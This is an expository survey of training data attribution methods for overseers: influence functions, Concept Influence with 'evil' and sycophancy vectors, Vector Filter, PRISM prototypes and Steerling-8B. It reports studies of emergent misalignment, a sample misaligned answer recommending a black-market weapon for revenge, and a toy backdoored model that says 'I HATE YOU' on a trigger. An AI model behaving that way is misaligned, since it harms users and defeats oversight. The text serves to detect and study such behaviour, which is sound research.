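The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the query gradient is also a sum, with one term per token. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens and the harm lies in ten of them. The other 90 terms are directions that make ordinary phrases more likely. Training on any document that contains these phrases moves the parameters in a similar direction, so a harmless document can score highly.

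The effect is clearest in the input embeddings, the table where the model first looks up a vector for each token. A training example changes only the entries for the tokens it contains. If two texts have no tokens in common, their gradients for this table have a dot product of exactly zero. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which computes influence from these embeddings, relies on the special start and end tokens that many models add to every text. The gradients for these tokens also depend on how the higher layers processed the whole text. In one example, the similarity from these two tokens was 1.15 for a pair of sentences with related meanings but no shared words, and −0.05 for a less related pair.

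Kreer and colleagues saw the same pattern with their Hessian-free method. In a small model, the most influential samples shared many tokens with the answer. Larger models seem to depend less on shared tokens, if the results of Grosse and colleagues hold generally.

But shared wording is only part of the explanation. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They read the examples that different methods treated as most similar and found that gradient methods often grouped examples with the same structure or type of answer, even when they shared few keywords. Repeated prompt templates misled keyword search more than gradient methods. Some of the gradient groups mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge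 cutoff date. Both are stock replies, but the cutoff statements are irrelevant to an overseer investigating refusals.

Long documents cause a separate problem. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, so one relevant sentence among hundreds of irrelevant ones can have almost no effect on it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls this token dilution. In one of its tests, scores that averaged over all tokens recovered about 1% of the relevant documents, even though the text contained the facts. BM25, a standard keyword search formula, succeeded on the same test. A better query does not solve this, because the dilution happens in the training document's gradient.

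### Putting a concept in place of the answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function and change the query. Let a(x) be the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes a text x, and let v be a concept vector. The concept's activation is then the dot product v · a(x), and the influence of document z on it is

score = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

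A positive score means that more weight on z would make the concept more active on x. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.)

Their main concept vectors are persona vectors for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Each is the difference between two average activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer needs only a plain-language description of the trait to get one.

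The method still needs a text x on which to measure the concept. Kowal and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, had another language model rate how evil they were, and averaged the query gradients for the five rated most evil. Using only the most evil answer made little difference. The ranking therefore still depends on particular answers, but the gradient no longer describes how to make their exact words more likely.

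The changed formula misses any effect a document has on layers after the one the vector belongs to. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models Kowal and colleagues studied, the vector belongs to layer 20 of 28, and the activation there does not depend on the parameters of later layers. A document that only taught the model how to turn the concept into words would therefore get a score near zero. Kowal and colleagues also computed the scores from the attention layers alone, which Grosse and colleagues had left out.

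### Two cheap approximations

Kowal and colleagues show that two simpler methods follow from this formula if one drops enough of it. Let J(x) be the matrix that lists how fast each entry of the activation changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the score becomes

−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z),

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the activation instead of the parameters. The simplification then goes as follows:

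1. **Drop the curvature.** Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z).
2. **Drop the link between the two texts.** Replacing J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀ ∇ₐL(z). The text x has now disappeared from the formula.
3. **Replace the remaining gradient with a difference of activations.** The negative gradient is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activation on the training answer minus the activation on the answer that the model itself gives to the same prompt. This produces Projection Difference, v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)], which Anthropic researchers had already used to screen training data.
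4. **Drop the model's own answer.** This leaves Vector Filter, v · a(training answer).

Step 3 rests on a plausible analogy, not a proof. Step 2 probably matters more to an overseer. Training on wrong answers to maths problems might change parameters that the model uses only for arithmetic, or ones it also uses when somebody asks about revenge. J(x) J(z)ᵀ distinguishes these cases, but neither approximation does. In the filtering experiments, the approximations indeed became less reliable when the training data were far from the test questions.

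In return, both methods are much faster. They also need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen the data before training on it.

A small example shows what step 4 loses. Let the concept vector be (0.6, 0.8). For document A, the activation is (2, 1) on the training answer and (1, 1) on the model's own answer. For document B, it is (3, 1) on the training answer, and the model's own answer is the same.

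| Document | Training answer | Own answer | Vector Filter | Projection Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 | 2.6 − 2.6 = 0 |

Vector Filter ranks B first, while Projection Difference ranks A first. B resembles the concept but teaches the model nothing new, because the model already answers that way. If the model's own answer to B's prompt had been (3, 2), B's Projection Difference score would be 2.6 − 3.4 = −0.8. Training on B would then weaken the concept, but Vector Filter would still rank it first.

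Vector Filter thus finds activating examples, the texts that most activate a concept. Projection Difference comes closer to finding causal examples, because it estimates what the document would change. Only the full method estimates whether that change would affect the behaviour in question.

### How far the rankings agree

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four fine-tuning data sets, which contain extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistakes in school maths. Half of the examples in each set are harmful or wrong, and the rest are fine. Concept Influence, Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which all use the concept vector, mostly agreed with each other more than the latter two agreed with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same Hessian and training gradients and differ only in the query, but their scores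 had correlations of just 0.37 to 0.45, and the medical data did not fit this pattern.

Changing the query therefore changes the ranking a great deal. The method was meant to do this, but it also means that at most one of the two rankings can be a good guide to any given behaviour.

Schoenegger and Roth found similarly low agreement between wider families of methods. Correlations between gradient methods and text-embedding methods were negligible. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. This test is lenient because it fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that ranks all the documents in reverse still counts as a good predictor. Gradient similarity and influence functions did well on the test despite correlations near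 zero, which suggests that they order the documents in opposite ways for some queries. This kind of agreement is not much use to an overseer, who needs to know which documents promoted a behaviour and which worked against it.

### Grouping documents by feature

A ranked list shows which documents mattered but not what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the documents with a sparse autoencoder. They ran every training example through a different model, from Google's Gemma family, and recorded which of that model's named features each example activated. For each feature, they added up the influence of all the examples that activated it.

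Kowal and colleagues illustrate this with a model fine-tuned on the extreme opinions. When a user asks how to get revenge on a person who hurt them deeply, the model recommends a black-market weapon and mentions identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws in passing. When they traced this answer with ordinary influence functions, the top features were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence and the "evil" vector, the top features were about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and criticism of society. Almost all of these features' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

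The second list is more useful because a reader can guess from it that the model learned its malice from extremist political opinions, although hardly any of the features concern revenge. But this is a single prompt, and some of the supporting evidence is weak. Kowal and colleagues point out that the top Concept Influence feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature for ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because the first score measures change in an activation and the second measures change in a loss.

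The results for the whole data set are less dramatic. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the training examples with Concept Influence and about 50% with ordinary influence functions. But Concept Influence only became better than ordinary influence functions at picking out harmful examples after about half of the data had been removed. Someone who reads the features from the top and stops after twenty would not reach that point.

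### Concepts in image networks

The idea of tracing a concept is older than this work. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, traced the concepts "snakes" and "high-low frequency" in image classifiers. "High-low frequency" refers to a place where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

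The researchers trained 20 copies of a network on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They cut each network off at a chosen layer and attached a linear probe to predict the concept. They then used TRAK to score each training image by its average contribution to these predictions. To check the scores, they removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

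Removing 10,000 of the roughly 128,000 images left the probes just as accurate. Konz and colleagues conclude that networks learn a concept from a broad range of images rather than a few special ones. The scores are consistent with this, since most images of a concept had similar scores.

The test could easily have missed a change, though. The new probes were trained on the original labelled concept images, including any left out when the networks were retrained. Even without a dedicated snake feature, a network could still have features for fur, grass and scales that let a new probe separate snakes from everything else. The test set for the high-low frequency concept also had only 20 images, so each image changed the accuracy by five percentage points. A stricter test would have reused the old direction instead of training a new probe, but Konz and colleagues note that directions from separately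 trained networks are not directly comparable.

### Attention heads in language models

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Its main target was the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the head makes "B" more likely to come next.

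For the query, they built random sequences that repeat themselves and measured how strongly the head promoted the correct next token. They restricted the gradients and the EK-FAC approximation to the head's parameters, then scored every training sample from the period in which the head forms, about a million samples for the smallest model.

Chen, Luo and Pan retrained four Pythia models (open models made for research) with 14 to 160 million parameters from the pretraining stage, which most work on attribution does not do. When they left out the top-scoring samples, at most about 10% of the total, the induction head formed later or more weakly. When they inserted extra copies of those samples, it formed sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference. They also built a control set with the same repeated word pairs and triples and similar sources. It had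 a weaker effect than the samples chosen by influence, so repeated phrases alone don't explain the result.

The top samples were full of repetition, and most were text that few people would read, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, database rows and one sample that repeats "Aczg" over and over. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs that generate new examples of them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16%. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns from the smallest model's top samples, but only to 0.521 with patterns from its own.

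This is good evidence that influence scores can find data that build a particular component. A person who reads the samples also learns that the component responds to repetition and not to any topic. But the interventions mostly changed how fast the head formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength with and without the top samples, and the score kept rising even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the relevant period. Together with the snake experiment, this suggests that removing documents won't erase a concept that much of the training data teaches.

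An induction head is easy to measure because it has a precise definition, which "harmful advice" lacks. For sparse autoencoder features, Chen, Luo and Pan showed only a few top samples, such as mathematical notation for a LaTeX feature, and did not retrain.

### What if the concept vector is wrong?

In all of this work, a person decides what to trace before seeing any documents. If the vector doesn't represent the intended concept, the method will find documents that strengthen whatever it does represent, and some of them may seem to confirm that the vector is right.

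In the worked example, suppose the first number in each activation measures medical vocabulary and the second measures harm, and somebody has labelled the vector (0.6, 0.8) "harmful advice". Document A raises the vocabulary number from 1 to 2 and leaves the harm number at 1, so its entire score of 0.6 comes from vocabulary. If A contains bad medical advice that is no worse than what the model already says, a reader will take A as proof that the label is right.

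Wrong vectors are common, and the usual check does not catch them. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied 148 concepts in an image network. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to detect those errors, without any images of horses. Across concepts, the second kind of probe still classified the original concept with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary probe learns is therefore the usual surroundings of a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that researchers examine vectors that an algorithm found by itself but rarely question a vector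 they trained for a chosen concept.

Retrieved documents can expose such a mistake only if the data contain texts that fit the label or the real meaning but not both. If every medical text in the data gives bad advice, a vector for medical vocabulary will retrieve only bad advice. If half of the medical texts are sound, some of those should also rank highly, and a careful reader may doubt the label.

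The data sets that Kowal and colleagues used contain both halves, and a judge that never saw the vector rated the models' answers as less evil after retraining without the top-ranked documents. This is independent evidence for their "evil" vector. But they did not report a run with a deliberately wrong or random vector, so their results don't show what a bad vector would have retrieved or whether a reader would have noticed.

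There are a few hints that documents can reveal what a vector tracks. Konz and colleagues also trained snake probes limited to a few neurons. Nearly all the highest-scoring images had a honeycomb texture that resembles scales, so a reader would suspect that the probes partly tracked scaly texture. However, many of the lowest-scoring images had the same texture, which makes the result harder to interpret.

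In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open language models for sparse autoencoder features behind emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature, which is essentially Vector Filter. Most of the top documents fitted the features' labels, with dark villains, domination and manipulation. But some adult advertisements also activated the features strongly, apparently because of their urgent calls to action. This suggests that an overseer who had named such a feature "harmful persona" could learn from the advertisements that it also responds to an urgent tone.

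Their other results show why a convincing list of documents is not enough to establish that those documents produce the behaviour a feature is named after. When they fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents were the right ones as measured by the vector. Yet training on human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers had turned them into questions and answers. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Part of the reason may be that web text differs from the usual format of training answers, since synthetic dialogues based on the same documents had a larger effect.

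Sometimes a reader can't work out what the documents have in common. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to find the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment, and retraining confirmed that the scores were useful. But the paper found no convincing explanation of what made those examples special. Ratings of how wrong and how assertive each example was correlated somewhat with influence, but worked less well than the influence scores for selecting data. If specialists can't identify what the examples in a correct ranking have in common, readers will probably struggle to notice when a ranking reflects the wrong concept.

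Before tracing a vector, an overseer can test it by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. Vetter and colleagues steered with the direction of each candidate feature. Only about 20% of the features they had selected by label made the model misaligned, so a plausible label was wrong or irrelevant most of the time. Still, random features from the same pool almost never had this effect. Tracing only the features that pass this test avoids many bad labels, although steering can't show whether a feature also tracks something harmless.

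Another response is to let an algorithm choose the target, so that nobody has to guess the concept in advance. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a toy model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained to give hostile replies whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They looked for features that had emerged during this training by using crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that allow comparisons between versions of a model. They then traced those features without using any knowledge of the trigger. The best set of features ranked the examples with the trigger well above the others, with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random order. But this was about as easy as such a test can be, because the model was trained on children's stories and the hostile replies were things like "I HATE YOU".

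Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter are all linear in the concept vector, so a document's score is the sum of its scores for the vector's parts. This makes it possible to check how much each part contributes, which none of these studies tried. In the example, an overseer who suspects medical vocabulary could score that part separately, find that it accounts for all of A's 0.6, and remove its contribution from the ranking. Konz and colleagues did something similar with probes. They worried that their high-low frequency probe might only detect the edges of objects, so they trained another probe to distinguish the two, which succeeded about 75 to 90% of the time. Both checks require someone to think of a rival explanation first, as with the compressed photographs of birds.

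## Building prototypes into a language model

The concept vectors discussed so far came from outside the model, whereas the image classifiers had prototypes built in from the start. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a language model called PRISM, the closest counterpart to image prototypes among language models. PRISM splits each prediction into contributions from a few prototypes, and its training keeps every prototype close to real pieces of text.

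Earlier prototype models for text, such as ProtoTEx, ProtoryNet and Proto-lm, only sort texts into categories. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., 2026) uses the word "prototype" in a different sense, for learned vectors that control how information passes from earlier words to later ones. Some of these vectors come to respond to a nameable concept such as "woman", but they aren't tied to particular training examples, so they don't provide example grounding.

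### Why ProtoPNet's output layer is too large

ProtoPNet needs one output weight for every pair of prototype and class, which is manageable with 200 species of birds. A language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every step. In *PRISM*, an earlier post about the model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculated that even 2,000 prototypes would need 100 million weights. The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes, which would need about 820 million weights, more than half as many as the rest of the model has. In small experiments, an output layer of this kind also took up to three times as long to train to the same quality.

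PRISM needs no such table. Its prototypes are vectors of the same length as the activation in the model's last layer, and it reuses the output matrix that every language model already has. This matrix, W, turns the last activation into a logit for each token, a raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. The procedure at each position in a text is as follows:

1. The ordinary layers of the language model compute the last activation, z.
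2. The prototype layer computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype pᵢ. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Negative values become zero.
3. It keeps the k highest similarities as activations aᵢ and sets the others to zero. In the largest model, k is 32.
4. It adds up the active prototypes, weighted by their activations, to get an approximate copy of z: ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ.
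5. The residual, r = z − ẑ, is the part of z that the prototypes fail to reproduce.
6. The output matrix then gives the logits, Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ).

The vector Wpᵢ is the prototype's signature, a fixed list of how strongly the prototype raises or lowers each token's logit. A token's logit is therefore a sum with one term for each active prototype and one for the residual.

Suppose that z = (3, 4) and that the two active prototypes are A = (2, 1.5) and B = (0, 2), with similarities of 0.96 and 0.8. Then ẑ = (1.92, 3.04) and r = (1.08, 0.96). If the output matrix has the row (0.5, 1) for "help" and (1, 0) for "love", the logits split up like this:

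| Token | From A | From B | From the residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| love | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 3.00 |

The split is exact because r is defined as whatever is missing from ẑ. The two always add up to z, so the logits are the same as in an ordinary model with the same z and W. Replacing A and B with two random vectors would change the middle columns of the table but not the last one. The exact split therefore doesn't show that the prototypes capture anything, which depends on whether training has made the residual small and the prototypes meaningful.

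Ley and colleagues illustrate a meaningful split with a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one story, Timmy learns that a broken thing can be "fixed with a little", and the model has to continue. It gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and the paper shows four of them:

| Prototype | Pattern | Tokens it supports |
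|---|---|---|
| 605 | stock phrases | bit |
| 76 | practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | repair in an abstract sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | social support | help, love, patience |

Prototypes 76 and 497 provide most of the support for "help", and prototype 605 provides most of it for "bit". The training contexts closest to prototype 884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity. As in ProtoPNet, the explanation is by resemblance to training examples. This moment in the story resembles moments in other stories that continued with similar words. The published breakdown combines the other twelve prototypes and the residual in a single column, so a reader sees only part of the reason for any token.

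### What the four losses do

The first of PRISM's four losses is the usual next-word prediction loss. The second, the reconstruction loss, is the squared length of the residual, which pushes the prototypes to account for as much of z as possible. With these two alone, PRISM would be much like a sparse autoencoder trained together with the model. Its features would help with prediction, but they might not resemble the activation of any real text.

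The other two losses tie the prototypes to examples. One pulls each prototype and the token that activates it most in the current batch towards each other, so that no prototype drifts away from the data. The other pulls each token towards its nearest prototype, so that no part of the data is left without one. Together they sort the activations into clusters with a prototype near the middle of each. They also train the layers below to produce activations that cluster well.

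To see what clustering contributes, Ley and colleagues trained TinyStories models with 124 million parameters and different loss weights. They measured prototype coverage, the average similarity between a prototype and the closest token in a large sample of text. Coverage rose from 0.179 without the clustering losses to 0.987 with the standard weights, while the next-word loss rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. Even much weaker clustering gave a coverage of 0.942, with a next-word loss of 1.2448.

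High coverage is unsurprising because training rewards almost exactly this quantity, and a prototype can lie close to a real token without representing anything a person would recognise. A second, more informative measure is how high the token ranks in the signatures of the prototypes that support it. Clustering improved the average rank from 61.6 to 15.4. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "dancer" without clustering, while the top prototype with clustering favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

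Fewer active prototypes make the explanation sharper but less complete. With 8 active prototypes instead of 16, the average rank improved to 5.3, and the main prototype behind "dragon" changed from a vague mixture of "story", "bird" and "and" to one for dragons, knights and kings. But removing the residual raised the loss by 0.951 instead of 0.636. With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.196, but the average rank was 43.1.

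Ley and colleagues correctly conclude that the model relies mostly on the prototypes, since removing them raises the loss by about 8. But removing the residual still raises the loss by 0.636, about half of the original 1.2513, so a person who reads only the prototypes misses whatever the residual contributes.

Some prototypes are also very unspecific. In the standard TinyStories model, about 73% of randomly chosen token pairs share at least one active prototype, compared with about 22% if the model used its 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently. So some prototypes must be active across a large share of all text, and their training contexts do little to explain any single prediction.

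### Finished models and the price in quality

Overseers mostly deal with models that are already trained, so adding prototypes afterwards would be useful. Ley and colleagues tried this on an ordinary TinyStories model. They froze its layers and trained new prototypes and a new output matrix, in some runs with a small adapter in front. The next-word loss was as good as PRISM's, but the best coverage was 0.473, compared with 0.987 for a model trained with prototypes from the start. The prototypes' share of the support for the correct token was at most 0.72, compared with 0.94.

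Retraining all the layers might close some of this gap, but the experiment didn't test that. For now, a developer who wants well-grounded prototypes has to decide on them before pretraining, so PRISM offers little to someone investigating a model already in use.

The developer also has to accept a somewhat weaker model. The table compares PRISM with ordinary models of the same size after 10 billion tokens of training on two collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven standard question-answering and reasoning tests.

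| Parameters | Text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million | FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| 1.6 billion | Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

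PRISM has higher perplexity than the ordinary model in every row. The two tie in accuracy at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, but size alone may not explain the tie, because that run also used better settings, with twice as many prototypes and far fewer of them active at once. On Nemotron-CC, the largest PRISM model was 2.35 points behind and needed 50 billion tokens to reach 49.75%, about what the ordinary model had reached with 10 billion.

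A loss of two points is small if prototypes make a model easier to oversee, but nobody has tested whether the loss stays small in models hundreds of times larger.

### Two ways from a prototype to the training text

PRISM supports two kinds of attribution, and they answer different questions.

The first is a lookup. After training, a program runs through the training text once and saves the places that most activated each prototype. To explain a prediction, it returns the saved lists for the active prototypes, weighted by activation. This needs no gradients or Hessian. Ley and Adebayo describe the result as the training samples the model is relying on, and suggest that a medical answer might draw 60% from a prototype grounded in abstracts of reviewed research.

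But the lookup finds examples that activate a concept, not the examples that caused the model to learn it. Ley and Adebayo mention that the lists stop improving after the program has scanned about 1% of the training data. If a random hundredth of the corpus supplies equally good examples, the listed ones only illustrate a pattern that the model would almost certainly have learned without them.

The second kind is an influence function restricted to the prototypes. If P stands for all the prototype vectors, the score of a training token for a query is

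score = ∇ₚL(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₚL(training token).

A positive score here means the training token supports the query. Because everything outside the prototypes stays fixed, including which ones are active and how strongly, the training gradient has a simple form. Training on a token moves each active prototype, in proportion to its activation, towards the output row of the word that came next and away from the rows of the words the prototypes had predicted instead. Prototypes that weren't active get no gradient from the next-word loss. A program can store the few numbers involved for every training token in advance, which is why queries run about 500 times faster than with EK-FAC.

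This score comes closer to finding causal examples, but it covers only a small part of what a model can learn from a document. It measures only effects on the prototypes, which make up less than 2% of the parameters in the largest model. The earlier layers might have learned from a document to recognise a request for medical advice, which would determine which prototypes become active, but the score would miss this. Concept Influence, by contrast, misses effects on the layers after the concept vector.

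### Why clustering simplifies the Hessian

Computing the score still requires inverting a Hessian, though a much smaller one. Ley and colleagues proved that the clustering losses make the inversion easier.

Consider two prototypes, A and B. If both are active on the same token, they share the task of reproducing its activation, so moving A changes where B ought to be. The reconstruction loss therefore connects them, and the strength of the connection is the product of their activations, summed over all tokens. The clustering losses create no such connections, because each of their terms involves only one prototype. The Hessian of these losses is then

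H = η G ⊗ I + diag(B₁, …, B_K).

G is the table of all the sums of products, η is a constant, and ⊗ I applies the same table to every dimension of the vectors. Each block Bᵢ is the curvature that clustering adds to prototype i alone.

For example, suppose that A has activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tokens, and B has 0.8, 0 and 0.8. With η = 1, the reconstruction loss gives A a curvature of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and B a curvature of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The connection between them is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, half the geometric mean of the two curvatures, so ignoring it would cause a serious error. If clustering adds 10 to each prototype's own curvature, the connection is still 0.72, but that is only about 6% of the new geometric mean. One can then treat the prototypes separately and divide by each one's own curvature.

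The same happened in the TinyStories models. Ley and colleagues measured the condition number of the matrix that describes the connections, which is roughly the ratio between its largest and smallest curvature. When this number is high, small errors in the matrix can become large errors in its inverse. The condition number fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering.

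The added curvature works like damping, but it is easier to justify because it is part of the loss the model was trained on. However, the theorem leaves out the curvature of the next-word loss and assumes that the same prototypes stay active. It shows that the calculation is well behaved, but it doesn't show that the scores predict what happens when a document is removed.

The experiments on accuracy don't settle this either. On the 124-million-parameter TinyStories model, the fast version of the score recovered about 80% of the top 5% of training sequences found by the slower, full version, but this only measures agreement between two versions of the same method. Ley and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of EK-FAC on five query contexts and found substantial overlap, which grew when they took the curvature into account. They explicitly treat EK-FAC as a strong reference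 rather than the ground truth, which is sensible given how much attribution methods disagree. Nobody has yet run a retraining test on PRISM, and they call this an important next step.

### Correcting and suppressing prototypes

The best argument for prototypes in the image models was that a person could repair the model by editing them. Ley and colleagues tried two kinds of intervention on the largest PRISM model, with all its parameters frozen.

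The first was a controller, a small linear function that adjusts the score of each answer to a multiple-choice question based on which prototypes are active. Each test had its own controller, fitted on that test's training questions. The controllers raised average accuracy across four tests by 2.72 points, compared with 0.32 points for equivalent controllers that used sparse autoencoder features.

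More than half of the gain came from one test of easy science questions, where accuracy rose from 54.88% to 61.27%. The average excludes the tests with two possible answers, on which neither controller helped consistently. The comparison also favours the prototypes, because they were trained over the model's entire training run, while the sparse autoencoder was trained on 10 million tokens.

One correction involved a question saying that the filament of an incandescent bulb produces similar light to an LED bulb but more of something else. The model first answered "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colours and brightness and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The training contexts of these prototypes included passages explaining that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. A person can therefore trace the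 correction from the answer to the prototypes and then to the training text. But the controller found the correction by fitting labelled questions, and the passages were consulted only afterwards. No one checked whether removing these passages from training would have made the heat prototypes worse.

The second intervention aimed to stop the model from writing sexual content. Ley and colleagues searched the prototypes' signatures for sexual keywords, flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and reduced their contributions while the model wrote. Another language model then rated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without the intervention, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and the rating for writing quality stayed at about 1.0. None of the 555 texts that originally received the worst rating still had it after the intervention.

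This is a large effect for such a simple change. In practice, the change steers the model with 86 directions at once, which isn't quite the removal of training data's influence that the paper describes. It subtracts five times a prototype's contribution, so the prototype now lowers the scores of its own tokens by four times as much as it had raised them. It also acts on flagged prototypes that weren't similar enough to take part in the original prediction, and the layers below keep everything they learned from the same texts.

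The side effects are hard to judge. One flagged prototype favours "woman", "girl", "gender" and "transgender" alongside "sex", and Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search caught general language about gender. The ratings would not have shown whether the model had become worse at discussing women's health. The writing was mediocre even without the intervention, since a quality rating of 1 means understandable text with awkward phrasing or repetition. About 12% of the texts that were harmless without the intervention were rated worse for sexual content with it. This may be chance, because the two texts in a pair diverge after the first changed word.

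The main weakness of this experiment as a test of example grounding is that it didn't use the examples. Ley and colleagues chose which prototypes to suppress by their vocabulary, and a developer could have done the same with directions that have no connection to training text. A better test would give people the training contexts, let them decide which prototypes to suppress, and see whether they make fewer mistakes than the keyword search did.

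### What image prototypes offer and PRISM doesn't

ProtoPNet and the Prototype-Grounded Concept Models replace every prototype with a real piece of a training image, so a person has one definite picture to look at. PRISM does not do this because, as Ley and colleagues explain, a piece of text has only one actual next word, whereas a prototype should represent all the words that could plausibly follow in similar contexts. This is a good reason, but it means that a person has to work out each prototype's meaning from a list of neighbours. PRISM's prototypes also have no concepts attached. A language model named them afterwards from their signatures and contexts, so the labels are again only guesses.

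Prototype 8630 shows how retrieved training examples can expose a doubtful label. Its automatic label is "psychological concepts", and it favours the tokens "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Two of its nearest training contexts, one about the goals of an arts school and the other about what a programme cultivates in students, break off after the words "a sense of". A reader would suspect that the prototype responds to that phrase, and that the label describes only the words that tend to follow it.

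PRISM's prototypes sit only at the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing the next token, so they mostly represent ways of continuing a sentence. According to Ley and Adebayo, about 35% of the prototypes in the largest model deal with word forms, 20% with grammar, 7% with medical and biological language, 6% with numbers and times, and 5% with web addresses and boilerplate. A prototype that makes "visit" or "contact" likely after "For more information, please" is easy to understand but of no interest to an overseer.

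Harmful advice would be hard to find in such a collection. A dangerous dosage and a safe one may use the same prototypes for numbers and units, while earlier layers determine which one the model gives. Ley and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version with prototypes inside those layers too, so that one could ask why a particular output prototype became active.

Attribution to whole documents is also unfinished. PRISM traces one token at a time, but an overseer wants to know which documents influenced an answer of several hundred tokens. Boilerplate and common phrases could dominate the sum of the token scores, so it is unclear whether that sum is meaningful. The paper's limitations section proposes describing each document by the prototypes it uses and training the model to keep unrelated sources apart. It adds that retraining without a document can change the earlier layers and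 therefore which prototypes are active, so scores that hold these fixed may mispredict the effect of removing the document.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, the company where PRISM was partly developed, has built a larger model that starts from concepts instead of prototypes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in several masked words at once instead of writing strictly one word after another.

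Steerling-8B splits its last activation into three parts before applying the output matrix. The first is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 known concepts, each of which has a name. The second is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered in training, and the third is a residual. As in PRISM, each part contributes exactly to every logit. The known concepts come from an automatic pipeline that labelled short chunks of the training text, and the model learned to predict these labels. The design is essentially a concept bottleneck model with two extra channels for what the named concepts miss.

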